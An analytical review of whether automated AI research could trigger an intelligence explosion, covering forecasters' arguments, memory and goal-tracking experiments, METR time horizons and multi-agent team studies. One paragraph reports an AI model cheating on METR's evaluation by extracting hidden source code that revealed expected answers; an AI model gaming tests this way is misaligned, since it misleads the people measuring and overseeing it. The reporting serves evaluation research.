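At least in mathematics, that limit is higher than Lambert thought. He wrote that it would be nearly impossible to direct 10,000 AI workers at one problem, but OpenAI has since done so with Navier–Stokes. AI research might still be harder to divide, because agents have to wait for training runs and share the chips those runs need. His last source of friction is that people decide which projects get billions of dollars' worth of computing power, though he expects this to slow progress only slightly.

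Growth models track how quickly technology lets a society produce more research effort. According to Epoch AI's *parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, forecasters also need to know how quickly the society gets better at using large amounts of effort at once. Epoch AI still thinks automated research would probably lead to a technological explosion, and the constraint mainly makes the date harder to predict.

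### Thorstad against the singularity

Philosophers have debated a bolder claim, the singularity hypothesis, that self-improving AI would quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad 2024) focuses on the growth this would require. If intelligence doubled every two years, it would take twenty years to grow a thousandfold. In a 2014 model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. Real quantities have seemed to grow this way for a time. A 1960 model projected that the world's population would become infinite in 2026, but growth slowed, and in 2019 the United Nations expected the population to level off at around 11 billion.

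Thorstad gives five reasons to doubt that AI will improve so rapidly. A claim this unusual needs unusually strong evidence. Good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. A single bottleneck can hold up the whole process. Physical limits slow progress, as they have with transistors, which are now only about ten atoms wide. And intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing power behind it. Between 1972 and 2022 the number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33-million-fold, but hardly anyone would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

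The second reason, declining research productivity, has the most data behind it. The number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research fell from more than forty in the 1950s to less than one in the 2000s. Chips improved steadily from 1971 to 2014 only because the industry enormously increased its research effort while the productivity of that research fell eighteenfold. Thorstad attributes the decline to the problems themselves, so in his view replacing human researchers with AI would not remove it.

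These figures undercut a step in Bostrom's argument. Bostrom models the rate at which an AI's intelligence, I, grows as the design effort going into it divided by the difficulty of improving it. If effort is proportional to I and difficulty stays constant, the rate is proportional to I and growth is exponential. To get an explosion, Bostrom also assumes that difficulty falls as 1/I, which makes the rate proportional to I², so that intelligence becomes infinite in a finite time. He defends this assumption by imagining that AI doubles in capacity every 18 months with constant effort, roughly in line with the history of computing. Thorstad replies that effort was far from constant, and that a doubling of hardware is not a doubling of intelligence.

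He makes a similar complaint about David Chalmers's argument that more intelligent designers build proportionately more intelligent machines. Chalmers's example was Alan Turing, whose small advantage in intelligence over an average person led to the computer. This is a single case from a time when the easy discoveries in computing were still available, and many contemporaries more intelligent than Turing designed nothing similar.

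Thorstad published his paper in May 2024, months before OpenAI released its first reasoning model, and his evidence comes from chips, drugs and crops rather than AI research. The chip industry's record can also support the opposite conclusion. Progress continued for four decades despite falling productivity because companies kept adding researchers, and AI copies would be a very cheap way to add more. Thorstad himself allows that diminishing returns may not prevent a modest advance beyond present knowledge. They threaten growth through many orders of magnitude, but surpassing human reasoning may take much less growth. Chess programs gained rating points only steadily while their computing power grew exponentially, and they still overtook the world champion in 1997.

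### Better models, with or without teams

The economist Noah Smith, who published Naam's post on his blog, wrote in his introduction that he wasn't sure how much the limits of teams mattered while the underlying models kept improving so steadily and impressively. He develops the point in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Noahpinion, 2026), noting that nobody calls AI's past three years of progress in mathematics an intelligence explosion. If progress continues at the same steady pace, he expects AI to be superhuman in most fields within a fairly small number of years.

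Smith accepts everything Naam says about copies, and the reply still leads to AI that reasons better than people. It also shows that Naam's argument doesn't cover the cycle of copying and retraining. Naam considers what many copies of today's models could do, whereas in the cycle the model changes after every round. By the standard of Naam's ladder, raising the chance of solving a hard problem from 1% to 5% is a small gain for a thousand copies. But developers can train on each solution, and if the training works, a single copy of the next model may solve such problems often.

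Naam argues in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) that improving the models has diminishing returns too, and estimates that the feedback would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. Naam also warns that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas reached a similar view. According to Noah Smith's blog Noahpinion, they found that AI progress has accelerated, but that each unit of progress costs more and ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. Smith thinks the outcome depends on whether ideas get harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them.

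### Outside the checkable problems

The second position began as a broader argument about AI and society. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compared AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society, rather than to a separate, superintelligent species. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) leave more room for dramatic progress. They call advanced AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly. They take the automation of AI research seriously enough to have founded a nonprofit whose work will include measuring how close it is.

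They question what existing measurements cover, because most tests of whether AI can do AI research use tasks on which success is easy to verify. AI has advanced rapidly on those tasks, but they see a "growing chasm" on open-ended ones. When they had leading agents conduct open-ended AI research and write papers about it, expert reviewers firmly rejected the results. This first round took place before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and they plan to repeat the test as models improve.

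Data from inside the labs seem to support this case. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), Naam compared the length of tasks AI completes in real work at OpenAI and Google with the length that well-known forecasts project. The real tasks were far shorter, and at OpenAI the gap widened between June and October 2026. Naam suspects that tests that software can grade tend to leave out the messy parts of a job, even in computer science. His comparison uses little data from Anthropic, which has not published equally detailed figures and where METR estimated that progress had doubled in speed.

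Kapoor and colleagues also argue that the pace of social change depends more on people and organizations than on what AI can do. AI may well speed up drug discovery, for example, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and the danger of untested drugs. Many AI executives pass over such obstacles, while many defenders of existing institutions treat them as permanent. The missing quadrant of the title is for people who take both the technology and the obstacles seriously, and who would ask whether computer simulations could replace some tests and how regulators might work differently.

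In any field where answers can only be tested in the outside world, institutions would slow the retraining of a model as well as its use. To learn to choose treatments, for example, a model needs data on which treatments worked, and collecting that data means waiting to see whether patients recover. Slow hospitals could therefore prevent a model from learning to reason better than a doctor, though they would not prevent a model that had already learned from doing so. Mathematics has no such delay, because a proof assistant can check an attempt as soon as a model has written it.

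Patel concedes part of this: well-defined coding tasks are a small fraction of an industry that he puts at 1% of the economy. But he also argues that AI research is checkable and its results apply broadly, and in a passage that Noahpinion quotes, he expects the supply of checkable tasks to grow enormously. An automated researcher working around the clock at ten times human speed would do about fifty times as much in a week as a person. Automated engineers could then build tens of thousands of times more training environments, which are practice tasks with a built-in way of scoring the result. That would bring many office tasks within reach of reinforcement learning. It would help much less with clinical outcomes, or with deciding which research questions are worth years of work, unless somebody finds a quick and reliable way to score those too.

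Other well-informed people agree with Patel. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, expects AI to begin automating AI research as it has already automated mathematics, and expects its abilities to rise much faster within a year or two. Christiano helped invent the technique of training models on human feedback and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation.

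Smith responds to the argument about institutions in Noahpinion, arguing that technologies often make little difference until they become useful enough to be worth adopting. After that, an industry may change quickly, as happened with electrification. On this view, a long wait in medicine or law would be poor evidence that change would be slow once it began.

### Erdil's one chance in five

In the debate that Patel hosted on November 27, 2026, Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, explained why he gives an intelligence explosion before 2029 only about a 20% chance, compared with Kokotajlo's more than 50%. Erdil also explained why his median date for full automation is as late as 2040.

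They disagree mainly about a "software-only singularity", in which a lab has a fixed stock of chips and a roughly fixed amount of data, apart from what AI generates. Better AI systems use that stock more efficiently to do research, which leads to still better systems, and the process might pack ten years of progress into six months. Erdil gives this a 10 to 20% chance over the next three years. The feedback would have to continue while efficiency improved by many orders of magnitude, and he finds too little evidence that it would. He has not proved that it would stop, so better measurements could raise or lower his estimate.

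Kokotajlo replied that AI companies are close to automating the whole research process, and that this is slightly more likely than not to happen in 2027. He expects progress to accelerate after that, probably by a lot, though he is somewhat uncertain about this. He thinks present weaknesses, such as the huge amounts of data models need to learn, would then soon disappear. He and Patel agreed that their probabilities were not very far apart, and that society needs a plan in either case.

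Erdil has already moved toward expecting faster gains. In a 2025 interview, listed by Metacast as *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, he and Tamay Besiroglu expected transformative AI in 2045 or later and considered an intelligence explosion implausible. Even then, they predicted that AI would eventually make the economy double every year or two. For 2027, Erdil now predicts AI that can beat any video game on the large online store Steam and robots that fold laundry at about human speed, while Kokotajlo predicts superintelligence.

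### The disputed facts

Behind these estimates are five disagreements that evidence could settle, at least in part:

- *Memory.* If models fail at long tasks just as often with good notes and a clear goal, the fault lies in their reasoning, and more memory will not start the cycle.
- *Copies.* Naam expects large teams to finish sooner without solving much harder problems. A rapid rise through copying requires teams to solve at least some problems that one copy could not solve in any reasonable time.
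- *Retraining.* Training on those solutions might give a model new abilities, or it might only make the model more reliable at what it could already do occasionally. In the second case the gains would run out after a few rounds.
- *Carry-over to other reasoning.* Patel expects progress on checkable problems to spread, directly or through better AI research. Kapoor and colleagues see the distance between checkable and open-ended tasks growing.
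- *The strength of the feedback.* Even if everything else works, each round has to make the next one easier by more than the remaining problems get harder. Kokotajlo thinks it probably will, Erdil sees too little evidence to say so, and Naam's estimate is that the feedback is several times too weak.

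## Whether memory and goal tracking limit long reasoning

If models fail at long tasks because they forget things or lose track of the goal, more memory and better goal tracking should raise their success a lot, even with the same weights. Researchers have tried both, and so far extra memory alone has helped less than this explanation implies, while goal tracking has helped more.

### Ways of extending memory, and what each loses

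A longer context window keeps the full text, but models use long texts less reliably than short ones, a problem researchers call context rot. Compaction frees up room by replacing earlier text with a summary, which loses whatever the summary leaves out. Notes saved in files can outlast both the context window and the summary, but they contain only what the model recorded and help only if the model later reads them. Stored lessons from earlier tasks can stop an agent from repeating a mistake. However, they omit most of the circumstances behind the lesson, so the agent may apply one to a task that only looks similar.

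A model can also call itself. *Recursive Language Models* (2025) introduced a method in which software stores a long input as a variable in a programming session instead of putting it all in the context window. The model writes code to look at parts of the input, split it up and send the pieces to fresh calls of itself. Suppose the input is ten years of a company's emails, and the question is which supplier raised its prices most often. The model might search for mentions of prices, sort them by year, give each year's mentions to a separate call that counts each supplier's increases, and add up the counts.

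*Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) formally defines a similar scheme, in which a call pauses the parent and starts a child that receives only the question the parent wrote. When the child finishes, the parent gets the child's answer but none of its reasoning. This keeps the parent's context short, but it can lose information the parent needs. For example, if the call working on 2019 found that a supplier had changed its name but returned only the counts, the parent would go on treating the old and new names as two suppliers.

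In the original experiments, ordinary models already scored nearly 100% at finding a single fact in a long text, so recursion could add little. It helped much more on OOLONG, a harder test that requires combining information from across the text. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026) repeated the core experiments with the open models DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2 and found that recursion can also make models overthink. They made redundant calls, which led to malformed answers, long delays and enormous token use.

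These experiments test long inputs, which don't always require long reasoning. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* does not count a search through ten million words as a long task, because many people or model calls could split the work. METR's typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already failed. Recursion helps less with such tasks because each new call has only the context its parent passes to it.

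### Large memory, weak control

People with a larger working memory tend to control their attention better and think more flexibly. *Strong Memory, Weak Control* (de Langis, Park and colleagues, 2026) used classic psychology tests to see whether the same holds for language models. It tested six open models from 2024, with 7 to 72 billion weights, on thirty versions of each prompt. The first five tests in the table measure working memory, and the last two measure control.

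| Test | What the player does | Models | People (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward digit span | Repeats 50 digits | 99–100% | 0% (typical limit 7 digits) |
| Backward digit span | Repeats 15 digits in reverse | 0–83% | 0% (typical limit 5 digits) |
| Operation span | Remembers numbers while checking sums | 92–99% | 53% |
| Reading span | Remembers words while judging sentences | 66–98% | 48% |
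| 3-back | Says whether a symbol matches the one three turns earlier | 67–85% | 75% |
| Flanker task | Classifies the middle letter when its neighbours point to the wrong answer | 40–60% | 93–96% |
| Card sorting | Works out a hidden rule that keeps changing | 12–32% | 77% |

The models outperformed people by the most when the task was only to repeat information. Their lead shrank when they also had to process the information, and most models had no lead on the 3-back test, which requires constantly updating what is held in memory.

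Card sorting is the most informative of these tests. The player sorts cards by number, colour or shape, and learns after each card only whether the choice was right. Every 10 to 15 cards, the rule changes without warning. Given the same instructions as people, five of the six models scored 30 to 32%, about what a player would get by picking one of the three rules at random each time. The researchers then added instructions to keep the same rule after a correct answer and try a different one after a mistake. A player who followed this strategy exactly would make about two mistakes after each change and get at least 80% right, but the best model got 52%.

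That strategy requires remembering only the previous turn, and these models could repeat fifty digits without error, so a larger context window would not have helped. The result counts against the idea that memory is the main limit, but it fits the other half of the first step, that models lose track of what they are supposed to be doing.

It is less clear why the models score poorly. *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs* (de Langis, Park and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier version of the card experiment in which scores were also low, but the models often kept using the old rule after it had changed, in 31 to 50% of their answers. In the later version, they did this in only 2 to 9% of answers with the standard instructions, and mostly failed to settle on any rule. Scores were low in both versions, but the explanation for them depends on details of the setup. Finding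 no link between memory and control in only six models is also weak evidence in itself.

The 2026 experiments also included models that reason in writing before they answer. With reasoning, models nearly solved the flanker task, and one small Llama model's score on the conflicting strings rose from 47% to 91%. On card sorting, its reasoning version did no better than the original, and another reasoning model scored 53% at best. Some models wrote 30,000 tokens without choosing a pile. De Langis and colleagues suggest that habits from other kinds of problems, such as repeatedly double-checking, hurt the models' performance here.

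All of these models are far smaller than today's flagships. The flagships are almost certainly better at following a rule, since agents have now spent eight days on a single operating-system project. But models stronger than the small ones still lose track of unfinished work.

### A to-do list that checks itself

The evidence comes from *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which introduces Recuris, a memory system for agents, and tests it on ten models. Recuris's working memory is a list of goals, each marked pending, done or blocked. Suppose a customer wants to return a lamp and change the address on another order. Both goals start as pending. The software marks the return as done only when the shop's database confirms it. If the agent tells the customer it has changed the address but never does so, that goal stays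 pending.

Recuris also stores skills from earlier tasks in an experiential memory. In the shop tests, when the agent drafts an action that would change the database, the software holds it back, shows the agent the relevant skill and lets it draft the action again. After failed runs, a separate agent works out which part of the memory system was at fault and edits that part, while the model's weights stay fixed. The software keeps the edit only if it repairs the failure without breaking tasks that already worked.

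The most informative comparison used 114 customer-service tasks from the τ²-Retail benchmark, with four attempts at each. The model was Doubao-2.0-Pro, which the researchers chose because it was not at the frontier.

| Configuration | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Agent alone | 58.1% |
| With stored skills only | 60.1% |
| With all the skills in the prompt, to use when the model chooses | 65.6% |
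| With the verified goal list only | 82.0% |
| With both, as in Recuris | 83.6% |

Stored skills alone made no statistically clear difference, while the goal list added 23.9 points. The agent rarely failed for lack of information. It made about nine tenths of the database queries a task required, regardless of the task's length. But in 42% of the runs that required a change to the database, it finished without changing anything. Recuris cut that share to 16%.

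The same memory, built from Doubao's failures, also helped stronger models. It raised the share of shop tasks completed from 72.4% to 87.9% for Claude Opus 5 and from 58.3% to 76.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Across four benchmarks, Recuris improved scores in 35 of the 37 completed pairings of model and benchmark, although many of the gains were small. The gains were between 2.5 and 3.8 points on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of largely unrelated command-line tasks. The researchers had to let the agent learn from repeated attempts at the same task on that benchmark, because they had tried thirteen times to build a memory that carried over between tasks and found no edit worth keeping.

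Two details weaken this as evidence about reasoning. Before the system had learned from failed runs, its memory layer made no measurable difference on the four models the researchers checked. So a generic to-do list was not enough, and the large gains came from goal tracking fitted to one kind of work. The benchmark is also a poor guide to general ability, since Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, scored 77.6% without any help, beating Claude Opus 5. Better goal tracking clearly helps an agent that knows how to process a return but forgets to do it, though it might do much less for one that cannot find the key idea in a proof.

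Yu and colleagues also write that the advantage grows on longer tasks. But when they divided the shop tasks into four groups by length, the gains ranged from 17 to 45 points with no steady trend.

### How errors add up, and how checking helps

Even an agent that never forgets its goal will sometimes make a mistake. Suppose it gets each step right 99.9% of the time, the errors are independent, and any one of them ruins the result. The chance of completing 1,000 steps is then

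0.999^1000 ≈ 0.37

If each step independently had a 99% chance of success, an agent's chance of completing 1,000 steps without an error would be about 1 in 23,000. At 99.99% per step, it would be 90%. Small differences in reliability therefore greatly affect how long a task an agent can finish.

Checking raises the chance of success because only uncorrected errors do damage. If the agent catches and repairs a share c of its errors, the chance of success becomes (1 − 0.001 × (1 − c))^1000.

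| Share of errors caught and repaired | Chance of completing 1,000 steps |
|---|---|
| None | 37% |
| Half | 61% |
| 90% | 90% |
| 99% | 99% |

An agent can also divide the work into stages. Suppose it tests its work after every 100 steps and redoes any stage that fails. Each stage succeeds about 90% of the time, so the agent needs about 1,105 steps on average to finish the job. If it could test only the final result and had to start over after each failure, it would need about 2,700.

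These figures assume that the test catches every error. A model that checks its own reasoning may miss the same mistake twice, but a proof assistant does not have this problem. A 13-million-line proof is possible because Lean can reject a faulty lemma before anything else depends on it.

The agent also has to be able to undo the error. Recuris reviews actions before the agent carries them out and audits the agent's claims of success afterwards. On airline-booking tasks, removing the earlier review lowered the success rate by 13.5 points. The later audit rejected 172 unsupported claims, but removing it made no measurable difference, because the agent had already changed the booking records by the time the audit ran. In software or mathematics, an agent can usually go back to an earlier version, so a late check is still useful.

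### METR's time horizon

The best-known measure of how long a task AI can handle is METR's time horizon, which defines a task's length as the time a human expert would need. An agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task it has a predicted 50% chance of completing. This reflects the task's difficulty more than the agent's running time, since agents usually finish much faster than people.

To build it, METR pays skilled programmers and other specialists to do the tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. An agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve to the results, which can be written as

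P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a human takes to do a task, h is the agent's 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half.

The horizon has grown very fast. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) puts it at about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1, 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in February 2026. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), attributed the growth mainly to models becoming more reliable and better at adapting to mistakes. Because errors accumulate over long tasks, we would expect these improvements to lengthen the horizon.

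By the spring of 2026, the best models were solving some of the hardest tasks in METR's collection, so METR had few tasks hard enough to measure them. Its estimate for Opus 4.6 ranged from 5 to 66 hours, and it warned that any figure above 16 hours was unreliable. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements using much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, which is a tenfold increase each year.

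The human times are a weak point because many are estimates. In the January version, METR (2026) had measured the human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that took eight hours or more, and most of the times in the November update are estimates too. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for this uncertainty. The trend is more trustworthy than any single horizon, because the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3.

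Cheating can also distort the measured horizons. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model exploited faults in the tests more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The model's measured horizon depended heavily on how METR counted such runs.

The tasks are also tidier than most work. Witkin points out in *Against the METR graph* that software scores them automatically, none involves dealing with other agents, and very few penalize a single mistake. The last point matters most for long reasoning, because an agent that can try again after an error will get further than it would on a job where the first error is final.

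Horizons are much shorter on real work. Naam calculates from the companies' own data that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. OpenAI's coding agents complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight, up from 23% and 13% in March, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). That is rapid progress, but the 50% horizon for this work is still a few hours at most, far short of a week.

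The same figures are a rough test of why long tasks fail. If errors occurred at a constant rate and nobody corrected them, doubling a task's length would square the chance of success, reducing it from 46% to about 21%. The actual figure is 35%. The comparison is imperfect because researchers choose which tasks to hand over, but it suggests that accumulating errors are only part of the problem.

METR's results for GPT-5 are more direct. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, close to the model's horizon, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If every attempt had been a coin toss, only about 3% of the tasks would have had the same result on all six attempts. Most of the failures therefore came from tasks the model failed repeatedly. More memory could still help with a task that overflows the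 context window on every attempt. But doubling the length of a session barely raised scores in controlled tests, which makes it more likely that the model lacked the skill those tasks required.

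## Controlled tests of whether more copies solve harder problems

The cycle of copying and retraining needs teams that solve harder problems than one agent can, and not only teams that finish sooner.

A team of agents may outscore a single agent only because it uses more computation, rather than because its agents work together. Ten agents working for an hour use about ten times as many tokens as one agent does in that hour. Researchers can check for this by letting the single agent use as many tokens as the team, or by comparing the team with the same number of agents that never communicate.

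### The arithmetic of best-of-N

The simplest way to use copies is best-of-N, in which they work separately and a verifier keeps the best result. Suppose the scores of single attempts follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The expected best of N independent attempts is then

μ + σ × a(N), where a(N) ≈ √(2 ln N) for large N

The best of N attempts is usually close to the level that only one attempt in N exceeds. Far above the mean, the share of attempts beyond z standard deviations shrinks roughly like e^(−z²/2). Setting this equal to 1/N and solving for z gives √(2 ln N), which is somewhat higher than the exact value for every practical value of N.

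| Attempts | Expected best, in standard deviations above the mean | √(2 ln N) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.18 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.15 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.03 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 3.72 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 4.29 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 5.26 |

If attempts at a task average 50 points with a standard deviation of 10, the best of 100 copies should score about 75, which is 25 points above the average. The best of 10,000 should score between 88 and 89, so the next 9,900 copies add about 13 points.

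These figures hold only if the copies' errors are independent, but copies have the same weights, so they share many blind spots. Suppose a share ρ of the variation in scores comes from something that affects every copy equally, such as a technique that none of them knows. Picking the best copy helps only with the rest of the variation, so the expected best score falls to μ + σ × √(1 − ρ) × a(N). If half the variation is shared, 100 copies gain 1.8 standard deviations instead of 2.5. If nine tenths is shared, even 10,000 copies gain only 1.2, which is less than ten independent copies would gain.

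A bell curve also has no upper limit, so in theory enough copies will eventually reach any score. In real attempts, scores often level off because all the copies stop producing new ideas at about the same point.

### Ten teams of ten

Agents that exchange ideas might get past such a ceiling. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* using Qwen3.8-27B, an open model with 27 billion weights. They chose 12 tasks that software can score, from writing fast GPU programs to producing a formal proof. Each agent had its own isolated computer and worked for 12 hours, or six on a cybersecurity task. On most tasks, agents could submit their work for scoring as they went.

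The researchers compared several ways of organizing 100 agents: 100 working alone, one team of 100, and ten separate teams of ten. A verifier kept the best result in each case. Team members shared a forum where they could post and read notes at any time. They had no manager or assigned roles.

Ten teams of ten beat 100 solo agents on 10 of the 12 tasks and scored 27% higher on average. A single team of ten scored 10% higher on average than the best of ten solo agents, so the advantage grew with the number of agents. The tasks use different scales, but a higher score is always better.

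| Task | Average agent | Best of 100 agents | Average team of ten | Best of ten teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proof of Carleson's theorem | 3.5 | 19.0 | 23.2 | 54.8 |
| GPU program for an attention layer | 7.3 | 11.8 | 13.1 | 16.5 |
| GPU program for a vision network | 3.6 | 6.3 | 6.7 | 8.3 |
| Design of a stiff, light beam | 7.8 | 11.5 | 11.6 | 11.7 |
| Finding a source of groundwater pollution | 49.1 | 89.3 | 76.5 | 109.0 |
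| Classifying the nodes of a network | 52.1 | 81.5 | 79.0 | 95.1 |
| Browser exploit | 3.8 | 6.0 | 5.4 | 7.0 |
| Balancing work across GPUs | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.82 |
| Mapping rock from gravity data | 9.5 | 33.1 | 22.3 | 34.6 |
| Placing advertisements on a grid | 62.0 | 77.3 | 74.3 | 77.8 |
| Choosing which data to label | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| GPU program for generating text | 0.72 | 2.36 | 1.33 | 2.16 |

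Carleson's theorem is a deep result about breaking functions down into waves. The agents received a Lean project with parts of the proof missing, and their score was the percentage of gaps they filled. The best of 100 solo agents filled 19.0%, while the best of ten teams filled 54.8%. Even the average team filled 23.2%, more than the best solo agent, with a tenth of the computation.

The average team also outscored the best of 100 solo agents on the next three tasks in the table, though only barely on the beam. On the GPU program for an attention layer, the solo scores cluster just below 12, so a few hundred more solo agents would probably not have reached the average team's 13.1. These results are the best evidence from controlled tests that agents that communicate can solve problems that separate copies of the same model cannot.

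A team may be unnecessary with a better model, however. On Carleson's theorem, a single agent running GPT-5.6 Sol beat the average Qwen team. For the same total price, five such agents reached 47.9 and eight Qwen teams reached 52.0. The researchers repeated the comparison on eight tasks with the stronger model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and teams clearly beat solo agents on only two or three. On Carleson's theorem, solo agents now led by about a point at every budget. Teams helped most on tasks that were still hard for the model.

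The arithmetic of best-of-N explains much of the result. In the network task, solo agents average 52.1 with a standard deviation of 11.8, so the best of 100 should score 52.1 + 2.51 × 11.8 ≈ 81.7, against a measured 81.5. Teams of ten average 79.0 with a standard deviation of 8.5, so the best of ten should score 79.0 + 1.54 × 8.5 ≈ 92.1, against a measured 95.1. Teams start from a much higher average, and the best of ten teams should still exceed that average by about three fifths as many standard deviations as the best of 100 would. The formula predicts the winner on 9 of the 12 tasks, but it works poorly where many attempts fail outright or hit a ceiling. It also implies that adding more teams will bring diminishing returns, just as adding more agents does.

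Wang and colleagues ran teams of 100 agents on four tasks, and ten teams of ten beat them on all four, by 8% to 30%. A team of 100 also scored lower than a team of 64 on every task, and lower than the best of 100 solo agents on two. The forum posts suggest that copying was the reason. Agents agreed with a named teammate more than three times as often as they disagreed, and in one run six of eight teammates resubmitted a colleague's new best solution within ten minutes. Copying spreads a good idea through a small team, but it can leave a large one refining a single approach.

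This fits Naam's doubts about large teams, but it rests on only seven runs with 100 agents. A forum shared by 100 agents also held thousands of posts, and its index showed each agent only the newest hundred titles and any it had not yet read. Two teams of 50 got the maximum score on the network task. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against crowded forums than against large teams in general, and OpenAI did get a proof using 10,000 agents.

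Wang and colleagues also tried giving each agent more time. On the network task, the average score rose only from 52.0 after six hours to 52.7 after twelve. Two agents that shared a forum for six hours, using the same total agent time, averaged 57.4. But the better of two solo agents averaged 57.6, so with two agents the gain came from the second attempt rather than the forum. The researchers took the six-hour scores from twelve-hour runs, and an agent given only six hours might have used its time differently.

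### When copies agree too much

In 1913 the French engineer Maximilien Ringelmann published measurements of people pulling together on a rope, and found that each person pulled less hard as the group grew. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, look for a similar loss in language models that answer a question together. They ask how many independent opinions a team is really worth:

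effective team size = N / (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

Here ρ measures how strongly the agents' answers agree, from 0 for independent answers to 1 for complete agreement. If ρ is 0.2, a hundred agents are equivalent to 4.8 independent ones, and adding more agents can never raise that number above five.

The correlation may fall as the team grows, so the researchers write it as ρ = c × N^(−β) and estimate c and β from experiments. If β is zero, the effective size cannot exceed 1/c. If β is between zero and one, the effective size keeps growing, but more slowly than the team. If β is one or more, it grows in proportion to the team. Values of c and β fitted on teams of up to five predicted the effective size of teams of thirty with an average error of at most 12%.

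In the main experiments, up to thirty copies of a small Qwen model answered each question separately and then revised their answers twice. In the debate condition, they saw one another's answers before revising. On arithmetic word problems, thirty debating copies gave answers about as varied as those of 1.8 independent copies. When each copy reread only its own earlier answer, the figure was about six. On hard multiple-choice questions, the figure for thirty debating copies was about 1.2.

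Bertalanič and Fortuna also ran a placebo test, in which agents saw answers to unrelated questions. On the word problems, the agents did about as well as when they reread their own work. Much of the benefit that other researchers had credited to debate therefore seems to come from taking a second look. Of the changes Bertalanič and Fortuna tried, only mixing models from different developers raised the ceiling, and a team of copies of one model lacks that mix.

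These were mostly small models, with 7 to 32 billion weights, and they chose their answer by vote. Shared errors do the most damage on questions without a verifier, where a confident majority of copies can be wrong for the same reason. A verifier makes shared errors much less harmful, because one correct proof is enough even if 99 other copies make the same mistake. Variety alone doesn't guarantee success either, since much of the extra variety on the word problems consisted of different wrong answers.

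### Training a model to manage its own copies

Wang and colleagues also tested teams with a manager. One agent assigned the work and collected the reports, while the other nine could not communicate with each other. On all three tasks shown, these teams did worse than both the forum teams and solo agents at every budget. On the groundwater task, the best of ten managed teams scored 68.4, below the average forum team's 76.5. Workers had to wait for the manager and could learn of each other's discoveries only through the manager.

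That manager was a model that had not been trained to manage. In *Avalon-M1*, by contrast, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained one model, Avalon-M1-Mini, to fill every position in a small organisation. It has 120 billion weights and uses 12 billion of them for any given token. One copy acts as chief executive, which plans the work and hires up to eight specialists to suit the task. The specialists differ from the chief executive only in their instructions and in the information they have received since they started. All the agents share files and a message board, and any agent can read another's full record of work.

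Most of the training works like the group comparison that labs use for single agents, except that each attempt is the work of a whole organisation. The software compares sixteen attempts at the same task. If an organisation's reward is above the group's average, the software makes all the text its agents wrote more likely, including the text of a specialist that contributed nothing. This is a crude way to assign credit. The developers of Kimi K2.5, an earlier Chinese model, had trained only the manager because they thought training all the agents at once was too unreliable, but Zarov and colleagues found that it worked.

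They also imposed a deadline, which they extended from two hours at the start of training to just over five at the end. An organisation kept only the reward it had earned by then, so dividing the work increased the reward whenever it got more done in time. Time spent on meetings and messages counted towards the deadline. A further penalty discouraged the chief executive from hiring fewer specialists than its budget allowed.

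The training covered 147 kinds of task. The average score across all sizes of organisation rose from 46.3% to 51.8% on 16 benchmarks held out of training. The table shows scores on six of these benchmarks after training. In the column headed "One agent, more tokens", the software refused a solo agent's answer until the agent had written as many tokens as the eight-hire organisation. In the last column, eight agents worked separately and another copy of the model chose among their answers.

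| Benchmark | One agent | Two hires | Four hires | Eight hires | One agent, more tokens | Eight separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
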